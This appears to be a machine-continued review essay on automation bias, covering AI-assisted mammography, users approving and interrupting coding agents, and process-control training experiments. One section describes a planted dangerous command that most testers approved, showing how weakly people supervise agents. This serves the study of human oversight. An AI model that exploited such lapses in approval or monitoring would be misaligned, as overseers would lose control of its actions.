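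The same review warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. For example, categories 1 (a normal mammogram) and 2 (a benign finding) both normally lead to routine screening.

### Reading the same mammograms with and without AI

A later study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), added the missing comparison with reading without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 28 cases that the program got wrong: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 mammograms without cancer on which it had marked something.

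On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from 10 of the 14 cancers to between five and six. This is stronger evidence of harm than the earlier experiment provides, because the same readers had found many of these cancers without AI. It also suggests that AI errors can mislead experienced readers without an experimenter first arranging a run of correct suggestions, though the readers may already have trusted such programs.

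The program's false marks raised median specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that readers correctly cleared, from 21% to 39%. Automation bias would predict a fall, because readers who trusted the marks would recall more healthy women for further tests.

Readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity even if they had ignored the AI. Everyone read without AI first, so the order of the rounds could have contributed. We can test this explanation with the 26 cancers that the program marked correctly, because readers should have caught fewer of them if they were generally more reluctant and more if they were following the program.

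Another explanation is that the false marks reassured readers. The program marked any area that scored at least 10 on a scale of suspicion from 0 to 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A reader worried about an area may have taken a score of 10 to mean it was probably harmless.

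Eye tracking gives some support to the idea that readers searched less carefully. On the cancers the program missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it does not show whether readers overlooked the cancers or saw them and dismissed them. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, so the program did not simply save readers effort.

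A 2025 study that Hall (2025) reported for Diagnostic Imaging found that similar marks helped. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they looked longer at the areas containing lesions and were slightly better overall at separating cancers from normal mammograms, but sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ. The studies are compatible if marks draw attention to the marked areas and away from others, which would help when the program has marked the cancer and hurt when it hasn't.

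Gommers, a researcher on the 2025 study, told the Radiological Society of North America that AI performs as well as radiologists in many studies, so the risk of wrong information is relatively low. This is a good argument that AI will help on average, but the rarer its errors are, the less radiologists will expect them.

In mammography, the program's failures to mark cancers did more harm than its false marks, which seems to contradict Wickens and colleagues. But an unmarked mammogram looks the same whether the program correctly found nothing or missed a cancer, so readers could not tell from the lack of marks that it had missed one. A false mark also gives an expert reader a particular place to check.

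### How far experience protects

Experts were better at rejecting the AI's false marks in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm.

| Experience | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
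| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Each figure is based on only 30 readings, and the experts' total could have stayed the same because opposite changes cancelled out. Still, the result is more encouraging than that of the 2023 mammography experiment. Experience may protect better against a false mark that an expert can inspect than against a missed cancer or a plausible but wrong category.

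Even a slightly wrong AI rating can mislead a radiologist. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category without telling the six radiologists who used them. According to the article, the radiologists followed the wrong ratings more often than the profession might like to admit. The study had only two people at each level of experience, too few to tell us much about whether experts did so less often.

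Wrong AI output did less damage in a 2025 study of X-ray reading, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which compared participants' diagnoses before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. If these effects stayed constant, the AI would improve students' overall accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about 58% of the time (13.0/22.6). But a missed fracture and an unnecessary scan are not equally harmful, so higher average accuracy could still come with more serious harm.

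The size of the effect also depends on which decision researchers measure. In a 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. Their BI-RADS ratings did not get significantly worse, but their decisions about what to do next did. In 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

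However, a changed answer is not always a sign of automation bias. In another 2026 study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainees said they had changed a category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, while others said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

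### Approval and interruption of coding agents

Software developers increasingly supervise coding agents, programs that edit files and run commands for them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined how supervision of its agent, Claude Code, changed with experience among users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could also let it run without asking and interrupt it if necessary.

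Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops.)

Anthropic suggests that automatic approval grows because experienced users change how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong, although the growth also looks like complacency after a long run of correct outputs. Users who approve actions one by one have less need to interrupt because they can reject a bad action before it happens.

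Growth in automatic approval can explain the whole rise in interruptions only if users interrupt much more often in sessions with automatic approval than in sessions where they approve actions by hand. Suppose they interrupt 21% of turns with automatic approval and 1% with manual approval, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. When automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns, as Anthropic observed, even if users behave the same way as before within each kind of session. If the actual rates are closer together, experienced users must also have started interrupting more within at least one kind of session.

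More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, they had received enough help to continue alone. Claude itself classified these reasons, and the data don't show how many harmful actions nobody interrupted.

Users may have been right to trust the agent more. From August to December 2025, its success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Because experience builds over time, users with the most sessions may also have used better versions of the agent.

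The people with 750 sessions are not a random sample of beginners either. A person needed about five sessions a day to reach that number between September and the report's publication in February. People who disliked the agent or found many errors had probably stopped using it long before.

Users may also have given the agent different work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. The estimated market value of an average session rose by 27% over the same period, so the shift doesn't mean the work got easier. In separate data from other companies' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical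 when a task has hundreds of them, so people may check less on the tasks where errors are harder to spot.

Each instruction from an expert in the subject led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice, and the difference remained after Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work. An expert who describes a job precisely may need fewer checks to get the same result.

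### A planted dangerous command

Usage logs cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not record which actions a careful person should have stopped. Researchers can get that information from an experiment in which they plant an error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect.

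Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. About 17% of those who received it early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who received it after 50 or more requests. Complacency would produce this decline, and the setup resembles the single-failure experiments because one bad request appeared among many routine ones. But unless the researchers chose the timing at random, the testers who received the command late may have differed from the others, for example by approving requests faster.

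A long run of harmless requests cannot be the main reason people missed the command, because about 83% approved it even early on. Some may never have read the requests, and others may not have understood the command. Testers working on someone else's code also had little to lose. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

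Ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence of this, since a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests were bad. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do not accept everything. But a plan can be unsuitable in many ways that a single routine command cannot, which could explain much of the difference in rejection rates.

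Whether it is a mistake to approve requests without reading them depends on how much damage an error would do. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds to read, a user must read for about 83 minutes for every dangerous command they could catch. That is a very good use of time if the command would delete a company's customer records, but not if it would ruin a scratch file.

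The experiment tested approval of single actions, not the supervision that experienced users reportedly prefer. If users catch so few dangerous commands when approving each action, they may lose little protection by giving up approval, but watching the agent protects them only if they notice trouble while it is running. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning equally experienced users either to approve each step or to watch and interrupt, giving both groups the same tasks, and planting the same harmful action early or late in the session. They would then count how often each group stopped the action before it did damage and measure how much work each group got done.

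## Process control and training with failures

People cope worst with an aid's first failure, so it may help to let them experience one in training, where it does no harm. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this in a series of experiments. Unlike the flight simulation, these experiments recorded how often people checked the aid.

### A life-support system and its diagnostic aid

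The participants, mostly engineering students, supervised a simulation of the system that keeps the air in a spacecraft cabin breathable. It normally runs by itself, but occasionally a valve leaks or jams, or a sensor breaks. An aid then raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis. If the operator accepts it, a 60-second repair follows. If the diagnosis was wrong, the fault remains, so operators soon find out.

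Operators can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. Each reading appears only when the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds. Operators also have to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at unpredictable times.

Because the program logged every click, the experimenters could measure complacency as the share of necessary checks that a person left out. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) identifies which readings a person needs to confirm each fault's diagnosis beyond doubt. Simple faults require two readings, harder ones require three or four, and the hardest require two readings and two test adjustments to the system. An operator who looks at three of four necessary readings before ordering the repair has a score of 75%.

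This score partly meets Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard of good monitoring, but it defines only what counts as a complete check, not whether one is worth the time. Suppose a complete check takes 15 seconds and a wrong repair wastes 60. If only time matters, checking is worthwhile when the aid is wrong more than 25% of the time, and this aid was wrong far less often. However, a fault in a real cabin would do more harm than a lost minute, and the experimenters had told participants to check every diagnosis. A low score therefore means that a participant neglected the instructions, but not necessarily that they used their time poorly.

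### Wrong diagnoses in training

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published the first full test in 2008, with 24 participants. During training, one group received some wrong diagnoses from the aid, while the other received only a warning that the aid could fail. After training, participants who had received wrong diagnoses checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, although some still skipped necessary checks.

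The evidence on commission errors is much weaker. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, five of the 24 participants (21%) followed it. With 12 people in each group, the difference between groups would have been statistically significant only if all five had come from the same group. A split of four to one would give a p-value of about 0.32. Participants who made the error had generally checked less, so better checking should help, but the experiment was too small to establish that the training prevented errors.

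A 2006 conference paper by the same three researchers, apparently about the same experiment, reports that participants who had received wrong diagnoses in training did not look at the readings more often while the aid was silent. They had become warier of its diagnoses but seemed to trust its alarm as much as before.

### Missed alarms in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, tested whether the reverse also holds by exposing some trainees to missed alarms. It analysed data from 23 students, all of whom had been told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. In training, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group and none for the other, and the diagnoses it gave were always correct.

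The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th. The last two rows of the table give the same overall figure for both groups because the groups barely differed.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings viewed per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
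| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Share of relevant readings viewed to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The training greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed alarm. The percentages correspond to 8 of 10 people in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even in such small groups (p < 0.01). The evidence that trained participants looked at the readings more often is weaker (p just under 0.05).

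Participants who caught the first missed alarm had not checked the readings significantly more often than those who overlooked it, so more frequent checking may not explain why they noticed the fault. During training, the experimenters told participants after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected faults. Only one group's training included faults without an alarm, so its members may have learned to recognise such faults as well as to expect them. A third group that practised detecting faults with the aid switched off, and never saw the aid fail, could help separate these effects.

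By the second missed alarm, the group without the training had become about as likely to notice the fault as the trained group. One failure during the test apparently improved their detection about as much as two failures in training had improved the others'. The trained group overlooked both faults equally often, which suggests that the second was not simply easier to notice.

The training had no such effect on commission errors. The comparison between the groups is less clear-cut than it looks, because by the 14th fault the aid had recently failed to report two faults to every participant. Even so, about three-quarters of them followed its wrong diagnosis.

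### Separate memories for alarms and diagnoses

Participants apparently judged the aid's two functions separately. If training with failures had lowered their overall estimate of the aid's quality, they should also have checked its diagnoses more carefully, but they did not.

Someone who kept a separate record for each function would behave in much the same way. After ten correct alarms and ten correct diagnoses, the Bayesian rule that gave 21/22 after 20 correct outputs gives 11/12, or 92%, for each function. With two missed alarms in training, the record is eight correct alarms out of ten and eight correct diagnoses out of eight. The estimate for the alarm then falls by 17 percentage points, to 75%, while the estimate for the diagnosis falls by only two, to 90%.

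Availability could produce the same pattern if the situation determines which failures come to mind. When the aid is silent, operators may remember the time it stayed silent during a fault. A diagnosis is less likely to remind them of that failure, and these operators had no wrong diagnosis to remember. The training might also have left them with a habit of glancing at the readings when nothing seems to be happening, which could persist even if they had forgotten the failures that started it.

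Experimenters could distinguish these possibilities by testing people again a week later. Participants would list the failures from training, estimate the reliability of the alarm and of the diagnosis, and then work with the aid. If people who had forgotten the missed alarms still rated the alarm's reliability as low, they would be using a stored estimate. If they rated it as high but still checked the readings often, habit would be the better explanation.

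Bahner and colleagues contrast their result with a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust spread from one function of a system to another, as it did between the drones in Jackson's experiment. The students had no sign that the alarm and the diagnosis shared a weakness, such as a faulty sensor. Bahner and colleagues regard the students' ability to tell the functions apart as a precondition for appropriate trust. But this also means trainers would have to demonstrate a failure of every function they want people to check.

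### Two feedback loops

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch proposed that two feedback loops determine how much people check an aid's advice. In the first, correct advice raises trust, and people put less effort into checking. If nothing bad happens, the effort they saved encourages them to check even less. In the second, a failure lowers trust, and people go back to checking more. The researchers expected a failure to have a much stronger effect than a success.

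They tested this with 88 students, who all trained with an aid that was always correct. In the main session, half of the students received a wrong diagnosis for the first fault. The aid then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before misdiagnosing the final fault. *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, appears to report the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

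Trust largely changed as predicted. In the long session, it rose over the first three half-hour blocks among students who had seen no failure, and a single failure at the end lowered it to slightly below its starting level. Among students who had seen an early failure, trust was still low after five correct diagnoses and then slowly recovered, but it never reached the level of the other group.

Checking did not change along with trust. Students who had experienced no early failure viewed 92.0% of the necessary readings, while those who had experienced one viewed 97.4%, and neither figure changed significantly over the four blocks. Under the first loop, checking should decline after a run of successes, but 20 correct diagnoses produced no clear decline. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, with 56 students, participants viewed fewer readings over time, but they dropped only those they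 did not strictly need. Manzey and colleagues describe this as more efficient checking.

The experiments are therefore better evidence for the second loop than for the first. Two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop, and the researchers note that such effects normally take months or years at work.

### How long one failure's effect lasted

Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore the trust lost after one early failure. The estimate is uncertain because students rated their trust only between blocks. The last rating before the second failure came after 15 correct diagnoses, and the next one came after that failure. Students also didn't rate their trust immediately after the first failure, so the size of the initial drop is unknown.

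A recovery this slow does not necessarily reflect a bias. If a Bayesian with a fixed record estimates the aid's reliability at m before a failure, making up for that failure takes m / (1 − m) correct outputs, the same ratio as in the picture test. This is about 16 at an estimate of 94% and 19 at 95%. Estimates this high are plausible because the experimenters had told students that the aid's reliability was high but not perfect. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2 would predict a much faster recovery, with five successes repairing two-thirds of the initial loss.

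Students who had seen the early failure kept checking more thoroughly to the end of the session. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour longer than it affects trust. But students who had seen no failure also kept checking at a constant rate. Each group may simply have kept the routine it adopted in the first few minutes, which would fit Langer's idea of an early, fixed attitude. If so, the early failure worked so well because it came before students settled into a routine. A failure halfway through the session would test this.

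The next table gives the number of students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, nine of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier failure made a commission error, compared with two of the 44 who had. Manzey and colleagues report this difference as significant (p < 0.03), but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of about 0.049.

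Nearly all of the difference comes from the short session, where the early failure clearly protected people after five correct diagnoses (p = 0.02). In the long session, after 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. The failure may have protected people only while they could easily recall it. But there were only five errors in the long session, so chance could also explain the pattern, and there was no sign in the students' checking that the effect was fading.

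The table also does not support the idea that a longer run of successes makes people more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Without an early failure, the error rate was 27% after five successes and 14% after 20. The difference could easily be due to chance, but growing complacency should have raised the error rate.

### Looking without seeing

Some people followed wrong advice even after making every necessary check. In the experiment with 56 students, 42 had an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly and the next one wrongly. Eighteen of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had looked at all the readings that contradicted it. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

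The students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, but those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual. The second group seem to have checked the readings without taking in what they saw.

To examine this, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation in the experiment with 88 students immediately after the final diagnosis and asked what the readings had been. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, five had viewed all the readings they needed, but four of these five could not report them correctly. Three of the four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis were correct, when it had been much too low. Only one student knew of the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

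These cases limit what the checking score can show, because a student who opens every reading but absorbs none of them scores 100%. Training could therefore raise the score without preventing many commission errors. It could also reduce errors by making people pay more attention to readings they already open. In the short session, for instance, none of the students who had seen an early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis.

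### Longer training and the limits of warnings

More practice with the aid would be a simpler remedy. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots 30 or 60 minutes of training with an automated monitor in a flight simulation. The monitor's reliability was low, moderate or high. According to their abstract, complacency was greater when reliability was high and constant. The abstract mentions no benefit from the longer training.

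There is little reason to expect longer practice alone to change a trainee's estimate of an aid's reliability. If an aid fails twice in every 16 events, an hour of practice contains twice as many failures as half an hour, but also twice as many successes, so the trainee becomes more certain of the same estimate. With a very reliable aid, the extra half hour may contain no failures, and the trainee only sees a longer run of correct outputs.

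The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* makes a much stronger claim, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey co-wrote it, and both of the 2008 training experiments had already appeared. The claim holds if "prevented" means eliminated. After training with missed alarms, two of 11 people still overlooked the first fault without an alarm, and the training did not protect against wrong diagnoses. But if the claim means that training does not help, it conflicts with the fall in omission errors from 80% to 18%. In the 2012 paper, Manzey and his co-authors suggest that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

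The claim about instructions has more support. Every participant in these experiments had been told that the aid could fail, yet eight of ten in the warning-only group missed the first fault that triggered no alarm. However, the experiments had no unwarned group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the warnings had any effect.

Two explanations could account for the advantage of experience over a warning. Operators can recall a failure they experienced, while a general warning gives them no specific failure to remember. Operators who experienced failures also had more information, because they learned that the alarm had missed two faults in ten. The warned group saw ten correct alarms and heard only that failures were possible. To separate these explanations, experimenters could tell a third group that the aid had missed two of ten faults for earlier users. If this group noticed missed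 alarms as often as the group that experienced them, the information would be enough to explain the advantage.

The successful results also come from only one research group and one simulation, with tests held within hours of the training or of the early failure. Among participants who saw no failures in training, the share who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20% to about 74% across the experiments. Differences between the faults, or in how well participants had learned the system, may matter as much as the training.

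### Calibration or lower trust

In the experiment with missed alarms, participants became warier of the alarm but not of the diagnosis. This is evidence against the idea that training with failures helps people catch more errors only by making them distrust the aid in general and check everything. Distrust also doesn't fully explain why the students who had seen an early wrong diagnosis kept checking, since their checking stayed high while their trust recovered.

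Neither result shows that people's estimates of the aid's reliability became more accurate. Bahner and colleagues report no such estimates from their participants. Manzey and colleagues collected ratings of both trust and the aid's reliability but published only the trust ratings. Neither paper reports whether participants who had experienced failures did worse on the secondary tasks, so it is also unknown whether the additional checks interfered with those tasks.

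The earlier Bayesian calculation gives a rough idea of what participants' estimates of the alarm's reliability might have been. The alarm worked for 12 of the 14 faults in the test, or 86%. At the start of the test, a Bayesian who had seen missed alarms in training would estimate its reliability at 75%, which is too low, and one who hadn't would estimate 92%, which is too high. After nine correct alarms, just before the first miss, the estimates would be 86% and 95%. On these estimates, training with missed alarms would have improved calibration, but largely because the experimenters made the alarm fail about as often in training as in the test.

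Real aids may fail far less often. Suppose an alarm misses one fault in 1,000. An operator trains on ten faults, two of which the alarm misses, and then sees it catch 100 in a row at work. By the same calculation, the operator would still expect it to miss about one fault in 37. An operator who had seen no misses in training would expect one in 112, which is also too pessimistic but closer to the truth. Training with failures would make calibration worse here. It could still be worthwhile if a missed fault is catastrophic and a glance at the readings takes almost no time, but in a busy control room the additional checks would take time from other work.

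Trainers could try to correct operators' estimates of the failure rate by telling them that failures are much more common in training than in service. Operators might then have realistic expectations and still remember what a failure looks like. But they might also dismiss the failures as an exercise and check no more than people who had only received a warning. An experiment could have groups with and without this explanation work with a highly reliable aid for several weeks, then compare their estimates of its reliability, how much they check it and whether they detect a planted failure.

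## Manual periods, displays and forced checks

Training with failures happens before an operator starts using an aid, but designers can also intervene during use. An operator may miss an aid's error because their attention is elsewhere, because they misremember how often the aid has failed, or because they accept its answer without examining it. Returning the task to the operator for a while mainly addresses inattention. Displaying the aid's record addresses faulty memory, and making operators think before they accept advice addresses uncritical acceptance.

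### Ten minutes of manual monitoring

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) describes a test of a temporary return to manual control, in a flight simulation like the one that had revealed complacency. Over three 30-minute sessions, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an aid watched the engine gauges. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed them back to the aid. In a second group, only people who had been missing too many of the aid's failures took over. In the control groups, the aid watched the gauges throughout.

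*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers for the US Navy, reports detection rates for what appears to be the same experiment, with 18 participants who were not pilots. During the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught about 35% of the aid's failures. The two groups given a manual period averaged about 62% afterward.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasted. A second paper in the collection reports that detection was about 60% in the first ten minutes afterwards, compared with roughly 30% for the control group, and that the gap then narrowed. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual period. If detection started at 60% and averaged 62%, the gap must have narrowed because the control group improved, yet the researchers describe the benefit as fading. One paper also describes three sessions and the other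 four, so their figures are too rough to give a rate of decline.

Both ways of deciding who should take over worked about equally well, but they were probably nearly the same treatment. The second paper gives the cut-off as 57% of failures detected. Detection averaged 35%, so most people in the second group must have fallen below the cut-off and taken over the gauges too.

Pilots also benefited from manual periods. In one comparison, eight pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions when working manually, but only about 55% of those an aid had missed. In another, pilots who had a manual period later detected more of the aid's failures than pilots who did not.

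Another experiment gave nonpilots two manual periods, 20 minutes apart, and their detection afterwards stayed above its earlier level. The researchers suggest that repeated manual periods could prevent the decline indefinitely, but the experiment lasted two hours at most, which is too short to show this. People may also have improved through practice.

### What the manual period changes

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), citing the 1996 experiment, states that automating a task turns it into an additional monitoring task for the operator, which people do poorly over long periods. During a manual period, the operator briefly performs the task instead of monitoring it.

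The aid cannot fail while it is off, so the operator learns nothing new about its reliability during a manual period, and their memory of its record goes uncorrected. If the manual period improves detection, it must do so another way, such as by restoring the habit of scanning the gauges. It may also remind the operator how often the gauges go wrong, because for ten minutes the operator has to deal with every malfunction instead of only the few that the aid misses.

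There is some evidence that manual periods change attention. Avril, Navarro and colleagues (2020), in *Return to Manual Control After Monitoring Automated Systems*, gave some of their 80 students two manual sessions during 90 minutes and found that these affected how long the students looked at the automated task. But students can look at a task without noticing a malfunction, and ten minutes of manual monitoring also gives them practice at spotting malfunctions. An experimenter could separate practice from renewed attention by having another group spot malfunctions in recorded gauge readings while the aid continued to monitor the live ones.

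A later experiment did not find the benefit. *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (Stader, Leavens and colleagues, 2013) compared two versions of the simulation software on two kinds of screen. Four of the five groups returned to manual monitoring halfway through, and one did not. The manual period had no significant effect on the share of failures detected. Mouloua, who also worked on the 1996 experiment, was a co-author, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation.

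The 60 participants were in five groups, so each group probably had about 12 people. A comparison between the control group and the one group that used the same software and screen would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. But the original groups were probably even smaller, at about six people each, and only a very large difference is statistically significant in groups of that size. The original estimate is therefore likely to be too high, and a gain of 27 percentage points is probably more than a designer should expect.

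### What a return to manual control costs

While monitoring alone, the operator loses the benefit of the aid's correct detections. The next table gives the estimated number of malfunctions that both the operator and the aid miss. The estimates assume 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, as in the original complacency experiment, and an operator who catches 75% of them without the aid. With the aid on, the operator catches 35% of the aid's misses before the manual period and 62% afterwards.

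| Malfunctions missed per ten minutes | Aid catches 87.5% | Aid catches 56.25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the manual period | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| During the manual period | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| After the manual period | 0.8 | 2.7 |

With the weaker aid, the manual period helps immediately, because the operator does better alone than with the aid. With the better aid, it causes 2.7 extra misses and then prevents about 0.5 misses every ten minutes. The benefit would have to last 50 minutes without fading to offset those extra misses, which is longer than the experiment tracked it. Manual periods are therefore least attractive for very reliable aids, which people also have the most reason to stop watching.

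A designer could largely avoid this drawback by leaving the aid on in the background during manual periods and having it correct a malfunction only if the operator had not responded within several seconds. Manual periods might have less effect, however, if operators came to rely on this backup.

Switching a task back and forth between a person and automation may itself impair performance. In the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance when people resumed a task after ten minutes of automation, but shorter cycles look worse. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, software took over tracking for two minutes at a time, between three and ten times per 20-minute session. Participants performed worse in sessions with more switches, though the effect appeared to be smaller when they chose when to switch.

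These results were preliminary, and people who were having a bad session may have called for help more often. The researchers partly guarded against this by replaying one participant's pattern of switches to another participant, who had no control over it. The second participant's poor performance could not have caused the switches, but the paper does not report the replayed sessions separately, so it is unclear whether performance also fell with more switches in those sessions.

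### Displays that make an aid transparent

Transparency means telling people how an aid works, how reliable it is, or why it produced a particular output. In the lecture slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens also counts information given before people use the aid, such as the conditions in which a self-driving car's sensors fail. During use, an aid can display its confidence in each recommendation, its reasons for the recommendation, or the raw data it used.

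Wickens summarises a 2022 review he wrote with Helton and others. Of the 15 studies, 12 found that transparency reduced the harm to performance when automation failed, and in some it removed the harm entirely. None found that it made failures more harmful. Wickens contrasts this with limiting an aid to diagnosis instead of letting it decide, which also makes failures less harmful but gives up some of the benefit when the aid is right.

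A count of 12 out of 15 does not measure how large the benefits were, and it gives small studies as much weight as large ones. Researchers may also have left disappointing results unpublished. Because the count combines very different remedies, a designer cannot use it to choose between a confidence figure and a graph of the raw data. Wickens warns against displays that increase workload or distract the user. In the flight simulation, for example, a user reading an explanation would have less time to watch the gauges.

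Displaying raw data makes checking easier. By the earlier rule for when checking the gauges is worthwhile, halving the effort of each check halves how serious a missed failure must be to justify it. But people may not take in what a display shows. In the life-support experiments, several students opened every reading that contradicted the aid's diagnosis and still followed the diagnosis.

A confidence figure can show people which outputs most need checking. Suppose an aid is right on 90 of 100 cases. It reports 95% confidence on 80 of them and 70% on the other 20, and both figures are accurate. The 20 doubtful cases contain six of the ten errors, so a person can find 60% of the errors by checking 20% of the cases. If the aid instead reports 90% confidence on every case, its figures are equally accurate but don't help the person decide what to check.

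According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey's review found more automation bias when people received no information about the aid's confidence in each case, and when aids recommended a specific action rather than only supporting the person's own analysis. A confidence figure is a prediction, however, not a record of past performance. If an aid is right only half the time when it reports 95% confidence, people will check those cases less, even though they need more checking.

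### Showing the aid's record

Telling people how often the aid has been right is the most direct substitute for memory. Schuler (2024) tested something close to this in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation. Participants kept a moving target centred while an automated detector alerted them to threats in a set of images, which they could also check themselves. Only some participants were told how likely the detector's outputs were to be correct.

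Participants with this information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster. The gain may have been small because everyone learned after each trial whether the detector had been right, and so could work out its reliability without help. They responded separately to the reliability of alarms and of silences, as a sensible user would with the two imaginary collision aids described earlier.

Schuler's combined analysis of earlier experiments is consistent with this. The more often an aid's alarms were correct, the more often people acted on them without checking, and the same was true of its silences. People checked more when the aid performed worse. A display is therefore most useful to people who cannot learn from feedback or have not yet had time to.

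A single overall figure for an aid's performance may have little effect. In the camouflage, age-guessing and drawing-tool experiments, people who learned an aid's accuracy or number of errors seemed to make little use of it. A running count shown during the task might have more influence, but none of these experiments displayed one.

A record of an aid's accuracy over its lifetime, like the Bayesian estimate with a fixed record, reacts slowly when the aid gets worse. A record of only the last ten outputs reacts faster but varies more by chance, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points for an aid that is right half the time. Showing both would let an operator notice a possible change without treating ten outputs as proof.

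A perfect success percentage can mislead when an aid is very reliable. An aid that fails on average once in 100 outputs has a 37% chance of getting its first 100 right, and the display would then show 100%. "No errors in 100 checked outputs" is more informative, especially with a note that this record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. This would correct the impression left by a long streak, when users can't recall a failure.

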